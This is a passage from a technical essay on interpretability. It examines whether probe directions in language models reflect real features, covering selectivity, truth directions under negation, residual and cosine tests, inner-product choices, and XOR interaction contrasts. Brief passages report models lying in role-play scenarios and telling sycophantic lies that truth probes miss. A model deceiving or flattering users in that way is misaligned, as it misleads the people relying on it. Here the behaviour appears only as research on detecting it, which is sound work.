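The errors so far make a direction look more like a feature than it is. In the earlier example of two rare features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, a linear probe made the opposite error and missed half of what a simple non-linear decoder could read. In the readout equation for this example, w₁ is +1 and w₂ is −1, so the interference from f₂ is exactly as strong as the signal from f₁, and no probe weight v can remove the interference without also removing the signal.

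The figure of one half follows from a short calculation. If f₁ and f₂ are independent and each has variance s², then h has variance 2s², and its covariance with f₁ is s². The share of the variance of f₁ that a linear probe can explain, known as R², is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

R² = (s²)² / (s² × 2s²) = 1/2

The variance s², which depends on how rare the features are, cancels out. A score of 0.5 could therefore come from a feature that the layer stores well, or from a correlated one when the layer doesn't have that feature.

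Training a more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, may not help, because the probe may learn to compute the answer itself. We could then infer little about the layer from the probe's success.

### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this risk. Suppose a probe has to predict each word's part of speech from its activation vector. In the matching control task, the researcher gives every distinct word a random label and uses that label wherever the word occurs, so "run" might always get label 7 and "blue" always label 2. Because the labels are random, a probe can only do well by memorising the label for each word. The measure, called selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

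Hewitt and Liang found that the probes popular at the time were not selective when tested on ELMo, an early language model. Selectivity also complicated comparisons between layers, because probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at identifying parts of speech, but probes on its second layer were substantially more selective.

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used selectivity to track 12 properties, such as part of speech and type of named entity, at 19 points in the training of two language models. They drew the random labels from the same distribution as the real ones, so that a probe couldn't gain on either task by guessing the most common label.

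Selectivity measures how much a probe can memorise, not whether its direction is a mixture. In the recipe example, a probe that reads only f₂ and ignores f₁ would identify recipes with 80% accuracy, because the two properties agree in 80% of texts. A probe with two weights can't memorise random labels for thousands of words, so its accuracy on the control task would be close to 50%. Its selectivity would be about 30 points even though it doesn't read f₁ at all.

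*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in π₀.₅, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. The researchers trained probes to predict how much of the current task remained, and a linear probe on an early layer reached an R² of 0.95. In a control, even very flexible probes did far worse on shuffled labels than on the real ones, so memorisation did not explain the result.

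They then changed the object in the instruction, for instance from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate", but kept the same images. These still showed the robot moving the pear, so it was making no progress on the new task, yet the probe's output hardly changed. The probe had probably learned to estimate progress from the images alone, which worked in training because the images and the instruction always matched.

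Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained a probe on a later layer, using data that included mismatched instructions labelled as no progress. This probe did respond to the change of object, but its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33. Part of that drop came from the rough labels and part from the choice of layer, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure how much the first probe relied on the images.

### Truth and negation

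The best-documented example of this mixing involves truth. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a language model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that it failed on statements containing "not", and concluded that it had learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposed an explanation of what the classifier had learned.

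They used statements on six topics, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" and "The giant anteater is a fish", and made a negated version of each by inserting "not". They ran the statements one at a time through LLaMA3-8B, a model from 2024, and recorded the activation vector in layer 12 at the last token. They then fitted this equation:

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average vector for that set of statements. The label τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, distinguishes true from false in the same way for both sorts of statement. The other direction, t_P, depends on polarity (whether the statement is affirmative or negated), pointing from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. The coefficient of t_P, τp, is +1 whenever the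 statement would be true with any "not" removed, so t_P may reflect whether Bhopal and India belong together rather than whether the whole sentence is true.

If all the training statements are affirmative, p is always 1 and the equation becomes h ≈ μ + τ(t_G + t_P). The two labels are then perfectly correlated, as recipes and quantities were in the worst case above, and a difference of means can only find t_G + t_P. On negated statements, true and false differ along t_G − t_P. Projecting that onto the learned direction gives

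(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

so the result depends on which of the two vectors is longer. If t_G is longer, the learned direction also works on negated statements. If they are equally long it is useless there, and if t_P is longer it gets true and false the wrong way round.

Training on affirmative and negated statements in equal numbers separates a general truth direction, t_G, from a polarity-dependent one. Bürger and colleagues tested both directions on topics left out of the training, using AUROC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher readout than a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfectly reversed. The general direction scored close to 1 on both kinds of statement, while the polarity-dependent one scored close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. They also had the model play roles that sometimes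 included a reason to lie, such as an estate agent selling a house with termites. A classifier using t_G and a separate direction for polarity sorted 49 lies and 55 honest replies with 94% accuracy, against 79% for ordinary logistic regression trained on the same balanced statements.

After Bürger and colleagues removed the two directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. They took this as a sign that some features track truth only within one topic. A truth probe trained on a single topic would pick up those features too.

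Later work has mostly narrowed the claim that the general direction is universal. *Truth is Universal* looked at one layer of each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to 0, meaning the probes classified true statements as false and false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers onward generalised well.

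The formula above predicts this pattern. In layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. In layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers t_G explained more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction account describes a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how models represent truth.

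They also found that, for simple facts, asking the model whether a statement is correct instead of just presenting it produced truth directions almost at right angles to the originals. On counting claims about five cities, a probe trained on claims about two cities scored 0.57, while one trained on claims about five scored 0.82. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the gap.

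*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that how well a probe transfers from affirmative to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, it found that probes transferred well across simple logical changes but less well to question-answering tests.

Researchers still use Bürger and colleagues' method. In *Social Priors* (2026), the general direction for Qwen3-32B perfectly separated true from false statements, both among affirmative statements and among negated ones. Without refitting, it scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on new statements in 15 models. These scores overstate its practical usefulness, because at a threshold that let through 1% of false statements, it typically recognised only half of the true ones.

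The general direction may itself be a mixture. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on Llama-3.3-70B for each of five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its original answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them.

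The angle between two probes poorly predicted whether one would work on the other's data. In the recipe example, the exact probes for "recipe" and "quantities" have a cosine of −0.6, even though their readouts have a correlation of +0.6. Ying and colleagues weighted the cosine by the covariance of the test data. This weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two readouts, and it predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

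The joint probe's success shows that truth can be read from one direction on all the kinds of data Ying and colleagues tested. They take this as confirmation that general truth directions exist, but the network needn't have a single feature behind that direction. Suppose the network had one direction for factual truth and another, at right angles to it, for honesty towards the user. A probe for either would perform at chance on the other's data, but the sum of the two directions would work on both. Ying and colleagues observed something close to this for sycophantic lies. The transfer among the other five kinds is better evidence of something shared, since each probe succeeded on kinds of truth that were missing from its training data. The steering results give some reason to doubt even this evidence, because steering with the general direction slightly lowered the model's performance, while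 steering with the specific directions raised its confidence in correct answers.

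## What orthogonality shows

A researcher who suspects that a candidate direction is a mixture can subtract the suspected neighbours and see whether what is left still predicts the concept. Write d for the candidate, and let the columns of W be the neighbours' directions. The span of the neighbours is the set of all their weighted sums, and the projection of d onto the span is the weighted sum that comes closest to d. The residual r is the rest:

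r = d − W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀd

The residual is at right angles to every neighbour. If it is zero, the candidate direction d is a weighted sum of the neighbours. If the readout along the residual predicts the concept on new texts, the neighbours don't fully account for d.

### The residual test on French cooking

On the mixture account, the difference of means for French cooking was ⅔(e₁ + e₂), so removing the French direction e₁ and the cooking direction e₂ leaves nothing. On the separate-feature account, the difference of means is ⅔(e₁ + e₂) + e₃. Removing e₁ and e₂ then leaves e₃, and the readout along e₃ is 1 for French cooking texts and 0 for all others. The test works only if the researcher estimates the candidate direction from the activations, because the fixed direction (e₁ + e₂)/√2 leaves no residual on either account.

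The neighbours' directions are also estimates, and errors in them can hide a real feature. Half of the French texts are about cooking, and on the separate-feature account the activations of that half include e₃. The difference in means between all French texts and all others is therefore e₁ + ½e₃, and the one for cooking is e₂ + ½e₃. Removing these two directions leaves a residual of length 0.27 instead of 1, and French cooking texts get the same readout along it as texts with neither property. The researcher can avoid this by comparing French texts on other subjects with texts that have neither property, which gives exactly e₁.

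An error in an estimated direction can also produce a residual that predicts the concept when no separate feature exists. Suppose the mixture account is true, but the estimated French direction is 10 degrees off, towards a direction that none of the texts use. The residual then contains a little of e₁, so every French text gets a slightly higher readout than every other text. Without noise, the readout distinguishes French cooking from everything else with an AUROC of 0.83. The AUROC falls to 0.5, no better than guessing, when French cooking is compared only with French texts on other subjects. A real e₃ would distinguish French cooking both from other French texts and from other cooking texts, so the researcher should run both comparisons.

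The length of the residual is poor evidence of a true feature, because sampling error alone makes it long. If each entry of a 4,096-dimensional activation vector has noise with standard deviation σ, a difference of means between two groups of 1,000 texts has an error with a typical length of 2.9σ. Almost all of that error lies outside the span of a few neighbouring features, so it stays in the residual. The error does not help predict the concept on new texts, so the residual should be tested on those.

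Even if the residual passes all these checks, they rule out only the neighbours on the researcher's list. If French cooking texts mention wine more often than the presence of French and cooking would suggest, an unlisted wine direction will remain in r and predict the concept fairly well.

### Enough directions can explain anything

The obvious remedy is a longer list of neighbours, but the test loses its meaning as the list grows. Any 4,096 independent directions span a space of 4,096 dimensions, so every candidate is some weighted sum of them and the residual is always zero. Shorter lists have a milder version of the same problem. On average, k random directions account for a share k/d of the squared length of an unrelated direction, where d here is the number of dimensions:

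| Random neighbours removed, 4,096 dimensions | Share of squared length explained | Typical length of the residual |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05% | 1.00 |
| 100 | 2.4% | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 24% | 0.87 |
| 2,048 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 4,096 | 100% | 0 |

In the imagined model with 1,000 animals and 50 attributes, some circuits read the "elephant" direction, but removing the attribute directions from it leaves no residual. The test would give the same result for a direction that no circuit reads.

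A weighted sum is informative only if it has few terms. If two neighbours chosen in advance explain 90% of a candidate's squared length, when chance would give 0.05%, the candidate is very probably close to a mixture of them. The 0.05% figure applies only to neighbours chosen in advance, because the best two found by searching a large set will explain more than that by chance.

### What counts as a small or large cosine

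Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles. If each is written as a vector of length 1 in d dimensions, its entries are around 1/√d in size. The cosine of the angle between them is the sum of d products, each around 1/d in size and with a random sign. These products largely cancel, leaving a total around 1/√d in size. For 4,096 dimensions this is about 0.016, and about 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03.

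We should therefore expect a cosine of 0.01 between a candidate and a neighbour whether they are two unrelated directions or two real features. By the lower bound in the previous section, the typical overlap of 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions is at least 0.015, so even features that a network had packed as well as possible would have cosines about as large as those of random directions.

A candidate direction can have a low cosine with every other feature and still be a mixture of them. An equal mixture of two orthogonal features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, but an equal mixture of 100 has a cosine of only 0.1 with each. Comparing the candidate with one feature at a time would find no close match, even though removing all 100 at once would leave nothing of it.

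High cosines need a baseline too, particularly after a search. The largest cosine between a fixed direction and m random ones is at most about

√(2 ln m / d)

In a layer with 768 dimensions, the best match that chance alone would produce in a dictionary of 49,152 directions has a cosine similarity of 0.17. A best match of 0.15 in such a dictionary is therefore no evidence that the candidate and the matching direction are related. Together, the ten best matches among 49,152 random directions would explain about 20% of the candidate's squared length, against 1.3% for ten directions picked at random.

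These figures assume directions spread evenly over the whole space, but activations usually vary far more along some directions than others. If 100 dimensions carried nearly all the variation in equal shares, differences of means between arbitrary groups of texts would have typical cosines of 0.1, however many dimensions the full space had. A researcher can get a fairer baseline by shuffling the labels many times, recomputing the difference of means each time, and recording the cosines.

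### How training arranges correlated features

Angles in a trained network also depend on which features tend to occur together. Elhage and colleagues studied this in their small networks by linking features into sets, so that all the features in a set were zero together or nonzero together, though their nonzero values varied independently.

With two pairs of linked features in two dimensions, the networks put the two members of each pair at right angles. With three pairs, that arrangement no longer fitted, and the members of each pair ended up side by side. In a larger network, with two sets of ten linked features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were almost orthogonal, so the overlap was mainly between features from different sets. Orthogonality helps linked features because they are always active together, and interference does harm only when both features are active.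 Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions.

When a layer has room for only one of two linked features a and b, it stores the combination that varies most, their principal component (a + b)/√2, and drops the difference, (a − b)/√2. Elhage and colleagues saw this with three linked pairs in a two-dimensional layer as they made the features more common. No pair merged when features were active on less than about 5% of inputs, one pair merged between 5 and 15%, and all three merged between about 25 and 50%.

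If French and cooking had merged like this, a text with f = 1 and c = 0.2 would have the same activation vector as one with f = 0.6 and c = 0.6. The layer would store only the sum f + c, so neither f nor c could be recovered from the activations. "French plus cooking" would be the layer's only feature, even though it mixes two properties. The residual test would give the wrong answer, because the differences of means for French, for cooking and for French cooking would all point the same way. The residual would be zero, and the researcher would conclude that French and cooking were the real features.

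A right angle between two directions can therefore mean that the features are unrelated, or that they nearly always occur together and the network had enough dimensions to separate them. A small angle can arise because the network has to fit many features into few dimensions, or because the researcher's method mixed a neighbouring feature into one of the directions. These results come from small networks, so it is unclear how common each case is in a language model.

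### Overlap by accident and overlap by design

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for features to share dimensions. In incidental interference, unrelated features share dimensions because they rarely occur together, as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" might. In structural interference, the overlap represents a relationship between the features, such as the order of the days of the week. A method that removes all overlap will lose that relationship.

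Their example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors are 120 degrees apart in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. To find such groups without knowing them beforehand, Ivanov and colleagues add up the matrix wwᵀ for all the feature directions. The total, which they call the frame operator, stretches the rock-paper-scissors plane by 3/2 and the heads-tails line by 2. Because the two factors differ, a researcher can identify the plane and the line from this matrix, and features in different groups don't interfere with each other. (Two separate triangles would both have a factor of 3/2, so this calculation alone couldn't tell them apart.)

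A researcher can't tell from the angles which kind of interference produced them. Rock, paper and scissors have the same arrangement as the three rare features in the first section, which shared a plane only to save space. To distinguish the two cases, the researcher needs to know when the features are active, or whether later layers use the relationship between them. Right angles don't guarantee independence either, because later layers can combine two orthogonal directions, so that changing the activations along one alters the effect of changing them along the other.

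### Angles depend on the inner product

All these comparisons use the entries of the activation vector h as ordinary coordinates. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, points out that a network's behaviour doesn't determine those coordinates. Suppose the next step multiplies h by a weight matrix M. Replacing h with Dh and M with MD⁻¹, for any invertible matrix D, leaves the product and therefore the network's output unchanged, but it generally changes the angles between directions.

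In the recipe example, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6. Let D be the matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). D leaves w₁ unchanged and turns w₂ into (0, 1), so the two directions are orthogonal in the transformed network, which has identical outputs. The exact probe for recipes, (1, −0.75), becomes (1, 0) in the new coordinates, which is also the recipe direction.

Cain tested how much this matters by inserting such matrices into two trained image classifiers, just before the final step. In a small network for handwritten digits, the cosines between activation vectors changed by 0.13 on average, but every prediction stayed the same. In a network for small colour photographs, the average change was 0.05. In both networks, roughly eight of each vector's ten nearest neighbours were still among its ten nearest afterwards. Cain measured angles between whole activation vectors,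 but the same algebra applies to feature directions.

The freedom is smaller in many language models because they rescale each activation vector to a standard size before passing it to a layer, and stretching the vectors can affect that step even though rotating them does not. Training can also favour some coordinates over others even when the outputs would be identical, so the original angles may still reflect how the network learned.

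If d = a w₁ + b w₂, then Dd = a Dw₁ + b Dw₂ for every choice of D. So a direction that is a weighted sum of certain neighbours remains one in any coordinates, with the same weights and a residual of zero. Changing the coordinates can change the size and direction of a nonzero residual, as well as any cosine. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a related point about the linear representation hypothesis, which it describes as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

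Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose a principled choice of angles for a language model's last layer. This layer represents the text so far with a vector λ and each possible next word with a vector γ, and gives each word a probability proportional to exp(λᵀγ). Any invertible linear change to the γ vectors, with a matching change to λ, leaves all the probabilities the same, so training can't determine the angles.

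Their proposal starts from concepts that can vary freely of each other, which they call causally separable. English-to-French and male-to-female are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because one word can't be in both languages. A causal inner product is a replacement for the ordinary projection that makes every separable pair orthogonal. Under certain assumptions, this formula gives one:

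⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, with each word in the vocabulary counted once. The formula is equivalent to whitening the space, which means stretching it so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction. The key assumption is that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so knowing that a random word is French barely helps to predict whether it refers to a man or a woman.

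In the recipe example, the same formula makes w₁ and w₂ exactly orthogonal if the two features are uncorrelated and equally variable. If the features have a correlation of 0.6, as in the previous section, the cosine is −0.6. An angle under this inner product therefore mostly reflects how two concepts are correlated in the sample used to compute the covariance matrix. Park and colleagues tested the formula on LLaMA-2 and found that it fitted the structure of many concepts. But they chose the inner product to make separable concepts orthogonal, so a right angle under it isn't independent evidence that two features are separate.

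They find directions using pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "roi", which avoids some of the mixing described earlier. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could pick up maleness, but a direction found from these pairs would not. Pairs can be ambiguous in other ways, though. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but they are also neighbouring playing cards, and one starts with k and the other with q.

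### Orthogonality in concept hierarchies

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended this approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal". They gave each concept a vector with a definite length as well as a direction, then proved that, under the causal inner product, concepts at different levels of a hierarchy should satisfy four relations. With ⊥ for "is at right angles to", the relations for living things include:

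- animal ⊥ (mammal − animal)
- animal ⊥ (mammal − bird)
- (animal − plant) ⊥ (mammal − bird)
- (animal − organism) ⊥ (mammal − animal)

The first relation means that the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a part at right angles to it. When a researcher removes "animal", something specific to mammals is left, which looks like a successful residual test. Park and colleagues tested their predictions on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Their results for Gemma-2B fitted the predictions across the WordNet hierarchy.

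*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reran the published code on categories that shouldn't have this geometry. In a set of emotions, joy and sadness were almost at right angles, although opposites might be expected to point in opposite directions. Five nonsense categories, each containing around 100 unrelated objects, produced the same pattern. So did animal categories when the word vectors were random and untrained.

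The critique explains why with an invented hierarchy. Suppose a vocabulary has six tokens, the letters a to f, in a space with six dimensions. After whitening, the six vectors are at right angles, and we can scale them to length 1. Now call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a by itself a "lant". If the vector for a category is the average of its members' vectors, then

blegg · (lant − blegg) = ⅓ − ⅓ = 0

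which is the first relation, for categories that mean nothing. (The critique adds the members' vectors instead of averaging them, and the relation then fails, but the average is what the original definition requires.) The result follows from the fact that every lant is a blegg, and it would hold for any nested labels.

Real models have many more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal. In Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, random vectors typically have cosines of about 0.022. According to the critique, the measured cosines would have to be clearly closer to zero than this to be evidence of anything the model learned.

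Lee and colleagues explain why a comparison with random vectors doesn't support the finding. If a random vector v replaces "animal", the relation requires v · (mammal − v) to be zero. In a high-dimensional space, v · mammal is close to zero, so the product is about −|v|², and if the vectors have equal length, the cosine is about −0.71. The random vector therefore fails the test because its length isn't zero, whether or not the model represents the hierarchy. Nonsense categories with nested members are a fairer control, and they also satisfy the relation.

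These controls undermine orthogonality as evidence for the hierarchy, but the hierarchy may still exist. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) argues that it does, and that it arises from how often words appear near one another. The paper predicts from those statistics that the main axes of variation among word vectors will separate large branches of WordNet first and finer ones later. It reports this order in word2vec, an older method for making word vectors, and in large language models. Random vectors would not be expected to show the same order. The paper's explanation doesn't require an exactly orthogonal direction for each level of the hierarchy.

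The original result also covers only the last layer and concepts that a single token can express. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "Babe Ruth", which the original method can't place under "baseball player" because the name takes more than one token. That study instead looks for hierarchies in the intermediate layers, where researchers usually find the candidate directions they want to test.

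## What activation patterns show

The residual test depends on estimates of the neighbours' directions, and errors in those estimates can hide a real feature or create a false one. A researcher can avoid estimating directions by grouping texts according to which of two properties they have and comparing the groups' average activations. This shows whether the two properties together add anything to the activations beyond what each adds alone.

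### Four groups of texts

To test "French cooking", the researcher collects French texts about cooking, French texts about other things, cooking texts in other languages, and texts with neither property. Write m₁₁, m₁₀, m₀₁ and m₀₀ for the average activation vectors of these groups, in that order. The interaction contrast is

Δ = m₁₁ − m₁₀ − m₀₁ + m₀₀

If the mixture account is correct, Δ = (e₁ + e₂) − e₁ − e₂ + 0 = 0. If the separate-feature account is correct, m₁₁ also contains e₃, so Δ = e₃. The subtraction gives the third direction, e₃, without estimating e₁ or e₂, and unequal group sizes don't bias it.

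Most neighbours cancel too, such as a feature for accented letters, which raises the averages of both French groups by about the same amount. A neighbour remains in Δ only if the contrast between its own averages is nonzero, as it might be for a wine feature. If the wine feature averages 0.6 for French cooking, 0.3 for other French texts, 0.2 for other cooking texts and 0.1 for the rest, its contrast is 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, so Δ includes 0.2 times the wine direction.

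Differences in strength can also produce a contrast. Under the mixture account, if French recipes are more heavily French than other French texts, with an average f of 1.3 instead of 1, then Δ = 0.3e₁. This contrast lies in the plane of the French and cooking directions, so the researcher should check whether any part of the measured Δ lies outside that plane.

As with the residual, sampling error makes the length of Δ unreliable. With 1,000 texts per group, 4,096 dimensions and noise with standard deviation σ in each entry, the error in Δ has a typical length of 4σ. The researcher can instead compute Δ separately on two halves of the texts and project one result onto the other. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they average out to zero in that projection, while a real contrast remains.

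With more than two properties, it is easier to reverse the probe. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes an "encoding probe", which predicts the activations from a list of features instead of a feature from the activations. One reason for this is that a successful probe for grammatical category may be identifying the word and inferring the category from that. If the list contains f, c and their product, the product's coefficient in an ordinary regression equals Δ.

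### Reading an exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of two properties is 1 if exactly one of them holds and 0 otherwise:

f XOR c = f + c − 2(f and c)

On the separate-feature account, a researcher can read the exclusive-or of French and cooking by projecting h onto e₁ + e₂ − 2e₃. The result is 0 for texts with neither property, 1 for French alone, 1 for cooking alone, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for both. A researcher can read the exclusive-or of two properties in the same way whenever a contrast has a component outside the plane spanned by the properties' directions.

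A probe for the exclusive-or (French or cooking, but not both) can distinguish the two accounts, unlike a probe for "both". On the mixture account, the four averages are the corners of a square, with French alone and cooking alone at opposite corners. No straight line separates those two corners from the other two.

Accuracy is a misleading score for this test. On the mixture account, the rule "f + c is above 0.5" gets three of the four groups right, so a linear probe can reach 75% even with no contrast. AUROC doesn't have this problem. If the four groups are equally common, it is 0.5 along every direction, because the two pairs of opposite corners share a midpoint.

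### Exclusive-ors of unrelated properties

In January 2024, an interpretability researcher tried and failed to disprove a claim that language models tend to make the exclusive-or (XOR) of two properties readable, even when it has no obvious use. The experiment used about 1,500 affirmative and 1,500 negated statements about which country a city is in. The researcher put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest, then recorded LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop. Linear probes trained on 80% of the statements predicted "mentions Alice XOR contains 'not'" almost perfectly on the rest. Probes for the XOR of every other pair of properties the researcher tried were also near-perfect.

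A centring check helps explain why the exclusive-or probe worked. The researcher subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the affirmative ones. No linear probe could then detect "not", but the exclusive-or probe still worked. The only systematic difference left within each set was the one between Alice and Bob, so that difference must have changed when the statement contained "not", which is what a nonzero interaction contrast means.

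The researcher also shuffled the numbers inside each of the model's weight matrices, retrained the probes, and took the results as evidence that the exclusive-ors were not there by chance. Some probes on the shuffled model scored well below 50%, because in a small dataset a word that happens to appear more often in true statements in the training data appears more often in false ones in the remaining data. A rerun used 10,000 texts to avoid this.

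Attempts to repeat the finding gave weaker results. One used a different model and replaced the statements about cities with product reviews. Its probes were over 90% accurate for the speaker's name and for the sentiment, but at most 75% accurate for their exclusive-or. A probe can reach 75% with no contrast. In Pythia-70m, a very small language model, probes for the exclusive-or exceeded 75% only in the last layer, at one point in training.

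One of the two kinds of explanation researchers offered is that these directions are useful. If a layer has directions for f, c and f XOR c, later layers can compute any yes/no function of the properties f and c with a weighted sum and a threshold. The exclusive-or of "not" with other properties might well be useful to a model, since "not" reverses the truth of a statement. It is much harder to think of a use for "contains 'true' XOR contains 'banana'", which the researcher also tested.

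The other explanation is that the exclusive-or is a by-product. Networks compute many features with shared parts, so the vector that a layer adds for f may change slightly when c is also present. Even the rescaling step in many language models could do this. Suppose every activation vector contains a constant e₀ of length 1, at right angles to e₁ and e₂, and the network scales each vector to length 1. On the mixture account, the four averages become

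e₀,  (e₀ + e₁)/√2,  (e₀ + e₂)/√2,  (e₀ + e₁ + e₂)/√3

These points no longer lie in one plane, so a linear probe can separate any two of them from the other two, even though the network has no feature for the combination. The part of Δ outside the plane is only 0.05 long, so a little noise would hide it.

Another researcher passed made-up features through ten layers with random weights, and could read exclusive-ors from the output if the input carried each feature redundantly. The random layers weren't trained to compute exclusive-ors, so this result favours the by-product explanation. It also weakens the shuffled-weights control, because shuffling may destroy the redundancy too.

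Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found a by-product of this kind in a trained network. The network had 1,000 neurons and 100 yes/no inputs, three of them active at a time. It was trained to report "both" for every pair of inputs. After training, about three quarters of each neuron's input weights were near 0.1 and the others near −0.25, with no visible pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes: those with a positive weight for both inputs (A), for only the first (B1), for only the second (B2), or for neither (C). The top half of this table shows Newgas's simplified outputs for each class, and the bottom half shows the weights that turn these outputs into three readouts.

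| | A | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, neither input active | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Output, first only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Output, second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Output, both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights to read "both" | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 |
| Weights to read "first input" | 4 | 2.7 | −4 | −2.7 |
| Weights to read the exclusive-or | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | −13.3 |

The network was not trained to compute an exclusive-or, but a probe can still read one from its activations. This takes weights about 2.4 times as large as reading the first input does. If a probe's training penalises large weights, and both the exclusive-or and the first input would fit the labels, the probe will therefore learn to read the first input.

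### Why the strength of an exclusive-or matters

That preference is relevant to a puzzle about linear probes. A truth probe trained only on affirmative statements fails on negated ones if the general and polarity-dependent truth directions are equally strong. A probe trained without statements about history should likewise fail on them, because "true" and "true XOR about history" have the same value for every training statement. By this argument, a probe should fail whenever new texts differ from the training texts in any property the model represents.

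Real probes usually do better than that. In the experiment with Alice and Bob, truth probes trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's. This is probably because exclusive-or directions are weaker than the truth direction. If the exclusive-or contributes half as strongly as truth does, the gap between true and false statements is 1.25 in training and 0.75 on the new texts, so the probe still ranks them correctly. The LLaMA activations are consistent with this. The word "not" was visible along the axis of greatest variation and the speaker's name along the third, but their exclusive-or appeared only from the sixth onwards.

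A model can make only a small selection of the possible exclusive-ors readable. Ten properties have 1,013 exclusive-ors of two or more of them, and the number roughly doubles with each further property. A theorem about matrices implies that reading every exclusive-or of n freely varying properties takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions. The 5,120 dimensions of LLaMA-2-13B would therefore be enough for at most 24 properties.

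Sometimes, though, the exclusive-or is the stronger of the two. In Bürger and colleagues' equation, the product τp is the exclusive-or of truth and negation, written with +1 and −1, and the interaction contrast of the four sorts of statement is 4t_P. In the early layers that Poulis and colleagues examined, t_P explained more of the variation than the general truth direction. Plausibly, the model first works out whether Bhopal is in India, then combines the answer with "not" to get the truth of the sentence. Truth, negation and whether the city is in the country are each the exclusive-or of the other two, so a nonzero contrast can't show which of them the model computes from the others.

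### The full range of activation values

Researchers often interpret a direction by looking at the texts with the highest readouts. For the candidate (e₁ + e₂)/√2, those texts would all be French and about cooking whether the direction is a true feature or a mixture, because only such texts reach 1.41. If it is a mixture, French news reports and English recipes also appear in the middle of the range, at 0.71. A sparse autoencoder's latent can hide this evidence because its activation is zero until the readout passes a threshold, so researchers should also look at the readout before the threshold is applied.

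In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined latents from a one-layer language model across their full range of activation. One latent seemed to respond to Arabic script, which they could identify automatically from the characters. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but it accounted for 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when its activation exceeded 5. Even 25% is nearly 200 times the base rate, but three quarters of the weakest activations had some other cause.

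The researchers weighted each activation by its size to judge how much these weak activations mattered, since a larger activation in a one-layer model has a larger effect on the output. Most of the weighted total came from Arabic script. They also looked for Arabic text that did not activate the latent, such as the prefix meaning "the", and found that another latent activated there. Across 40 million tokens, the latent's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with their measure of Arabic script. The researchers chose latents that were easy to test in this way. Arabic script can be identified by its characters, but there is no equivalent list of characters for a subject such as fantasy games.

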